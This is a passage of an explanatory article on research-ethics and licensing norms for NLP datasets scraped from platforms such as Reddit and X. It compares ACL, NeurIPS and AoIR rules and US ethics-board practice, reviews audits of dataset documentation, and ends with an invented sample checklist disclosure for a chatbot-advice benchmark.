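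ARR discourages reviewers from referring too many papers for ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, advise that a copyright or consent problem does not by itself justify a full ethics review, and that reviewers should raise it in their ordinary comments instead. This saves time, but a benchmark of posts collected without consent may never reach an ethics specialist.

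Starting with EMNLP 2025, a large ACL conference, organisers publish each accepted paper's Responsible NLP Checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Anyone who downloads a dataset can now compare it with what its builders told the reviewers. If they find a serious breach, the ACL can publish a correction or, in rare cases, retract the paper.

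### How NeurIPS and internet researchers differ

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a separate track for papers on datasets and evaluation. Builders who submit a new dataset must describe it in Croissant, a standard format that programs can read. In 2026 the track's chairs added compulsory fields on responsible use, which they hope will reduce misuse and misleading conclusions (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The fields cover the dataset's limitations, biases, suitable uses and social impact, and any sensitive information in it, such as health data or political beliefs. NeurIPS warns that leaving out these fields may be grounds for rejection.

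NeurIPS is stricter than the ACL on consent. Its code of ethics requires people who build datasets from real people's data to ask for explicit consent, or to explain why they couldn't. The advice team can message Reddit users, so its only excuse for not asking would be that few would reply, which would skew the sample. The code also bars researchers from using datasets that their makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. This would rule out most uses of a leftover copy of the Mastodon or Bluesky collections.

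NeurIPS also presses harder for open data, which can conflict with protecting the people in it. NeurIPS requires the data for accepted papers to be publicly available by the final-version deadline. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2026) allows gated access only if the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. The application process must be quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed for many years. Builders may not use gated access merely to put data behind a transfer agreement.

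The advice team could argue that posts about illness and abuse are sensitive enough to qualify. A team that restricts access to ordinary tweets because X forbids public release would have a weaker case. A hosted test also fits the rules poorly, because NeurIPS lets builders keep some test items private but expects the public part to be the paper's main contribution.

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), many of whose members work in the social sciences and humanities, has issued ethics guidelines since 2002 instead of submission rules. Version 3.0, from 2019, extended them to big data, AI and the whole course of a project, according to AoIR's *Ethics in Internet Research Roundtable* (2026). The guidelines consist mainly of questions for researchers to consider at each stage, and the duty to protect people grows with their vulnerability. This approach suits an advice forum, where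 posts range from everyday disputes to domestic violence, but it gives reviewers no fixed list to check a dataset against.

Internet researchers also disagree about platform terms. At AoIR's 2025 conference, Ari Stillman argued that platforms often write their terms to frustrate critical research, and that this may justify ignoring them (summarised in Bruns 2025, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*). He added that researchers still have obligations to users. They might, for example, identify themselves when they enter a forum and respond to what its members want. This is Stillman's opinion, not AoIR policy. An ACL author who ignored a platform's terms on these grounds would have to disclose the terms under B2 and defend the breach as serving the public good.

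### Why ethics boards often decline to review public posts

US ethics boards work from a legal definition in section 46.102 of the federal research regulations. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, and then uses it;
- obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information.

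Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record. A researcher who downloads public Reddit posts does not interact with anyone, and a board will usually find that the posts are not private. Because the definition requires information to be both identifiable and private, the posts can fall outside it even if they contain full names.

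On 16 June 2025, for example, the review board at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln decided that the project behind ISAAC, a corpus of 527 million Reddit posts, was not human-subjects research. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, this was because the project studied existing public data without intervention or interaction, and the team would remove user-level identifiers before analysing the data. Two other universities involved in the project left the review to Nebraska, so the ruling covered all three.

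The second ground covers only the team's own analysis, not the released corpus, which keeps the Post IDs. So a builder who wants useful advice from a board should describe both the study and the planned release.

Critics object that research can be harmful even if it does not count as human-subjects research. The definition determines which projects a board must review, and a project outside it can still expose someone's illness to an employer. Even when a US board reviews a project, under the regulations it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings as research risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the usual scope of ethics committees is too narrow for AI research, partly because many guidelines exempt public and repurposed datasets.

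Defenders of the narrow scope reply that boards exist to protect people from what researchers do to them. A historian does not need a board's approval to quote old letters to a newspaper, and requiring approval for every study of public text would overwhelm committees that may know little about data security or copyright. Privacy law, peer review and the checklist also provide safeguards.

This is a good argument against sending every text project to a board, but a board's ruling is not evidence that a dataset is safe to release. Hemmatian and colleagues did not treat it as such. They regard even public posts about social groups as ethically sensitive, and their university's lawyers helped them write the data agreement, which bans re-identification, surveillance and training generative AI on the corpus. A team whose board declines to review its benchmark can likewise ask colleagues, forum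 members or a data protection officer to examine the release.

### How far practice follows the norms

In a 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 hate speech datasets, about half of which came from Twitter. Only 14 papers reported ethics approval or an exemption, and only 21 discussed anonymisation, the most common ethical topic. For 78 datasets, the builders reported nothing about the annotators' backgrounds, and for 69 they did not clearly explain how they had checked the quality of the data.

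These figures do not measure compliance with today's ACL rules. Many of the datasets are older than the checklist, and Wang and colleagues found that most recent papers address ethics at least in part.

In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, most of them well-cited collections of video or speech. They used 143 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the documentation mentioned that people consented. A "no" meant only that the documentation didn't mention something. Few datasets had documentation on consent, privacy or harmful content. Builders who recruited or recorded people directly were more likely to cover these subjects. Unlike scraping a website, recruiting volunteers requires explaining the project to them.

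The results for voice recordings may not carry over exactly to Reddit posts. But the 2026 audit of missing licence texts found similar gaps in licence documentation for datasets in general. The checklists published since EMNLP 2025 should allow better audits, because researchers can compare answers to the same questions across hundreds of papers.

### "We follow the platform's terms and release for research use only"

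Sentences like this are common in dataset papers. It may be true, but it leaves most of a reader's questions unanswered:

- Which of the platform's documents did the team follow, and on what date?
- Did the platform approve this project, and did its approval cover sharing the posts?
- What allows the team to publish text that belongs to the people who wrote it?
- Does "research use" include a company's laboratory, or a test that decides whether a product is ready for sale?
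- Is there a licence or signed agreement that binds users, or only a sentence in a paper?
- What personal details remain, and can a search for the wording find the author?
- Did anyone consent, and did an ethics board consider the release?
- What happens when someone deletes a post or objects to its use?

The sentence can contradict itself, because a team that publishes full tweets in a public repository breaks X's terms even if only researchers use the data. To meet B2, the sentence would also need to name each licence and give the source's actual terms.

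### A model disclosure for the advice benchmark

Dataset builders can write a fuller statement without cutting any of the research, because ARR does not count the checklist or an ethics section at the end of a paper towards the page limit. ARR also tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

Suppose the advice team works at a university in the EU and chooses a hosted test with a small set of public examples. It could write the following, in which all the facts and figures are invented:

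> **Licences and terms (B2).** We collected posts from one advice forum through Reddit's API between January and March 2026, under the terms in force on 5 January. Reddit approved the project in writing, including tests of commercial chatbots, but did not approve publication of the posts. We copied them under our country's version of Article 3 of the EU copyright directive. The posts belong to their authors, and we do not license them. Volunteers donated 300 other posts, which we publish with our labels under CC BY 4.0. Our code has an MIT licence. **Intended use (B3).** The test measures whether chatbots approve of harmful behaviour in personal disputes. Companies may submit chatbots and publish their scores. Nobody may use the hosted posts to train a model or to study the people in them. A high score does not show that a chatbot gives safe medical or legal advice. **Identifying and offensive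 content (B4).** We deleted account names, ran a name tagger and had two people read every post. In a final check of 500 posts, we found a missed identifier in 11, so about 100 of the other 4,500 may still contain one. A search for a post's exact words may also find its author. We therefore keep the text on our server and send it only to chatbot services that have agreed not to keep it or train on it. We kept swearing and replaced slurs with tokens. **Documentation (B5).** We started with 12,000 posts in English. We removed 5,400 that had disappeared from Reddit after 30 days, 900 that revealed another person's secret or described present danger, 450 by authors already in the set, and 250 that were spam or unsafe to keep. This left 5,000. We do not know the authors' ages or countries. Three of us, all graduates living in the same country, labelled every post, and we disagreed at first on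 29% of them. **Consent (D3).** The volunteers gave written consent, but the people who wrote the 5,000 hosted posts did not. Before fixing the set, we wrote to 200 of them. Fourteen replied, and we left out the two who objected. We have published a notice with a contact address. Each week we delete any post that has disappeared from Reddit, and we remove posts when anyone described in them objects. We did not contact the people described, because that could have exposed the authors. **Ethics review (D4).** Our ethics board ruled that research on public posts did not need its approval. We asked separately about the hosted test, and the board advised us to leave out people in present danger. Our data protection officer reviewed our impact assessment. We rely on our university's public task and, for sensitive data, on our country's research law.

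Readers have the facts they need to argue that the team should have asked every author, or that three similar graduates are poor judges of other people's quarrels. Later users also know what the team did not check.

The team would need a different plan for NeurIPS. The 5,000 hosted posts would count only as a private test set, so reviewers would judge the paper mainly on the 300 donated posts. To get credit for the larger set, the team would have to seek the exception for gated access and persuade Reddit to let it share the text.
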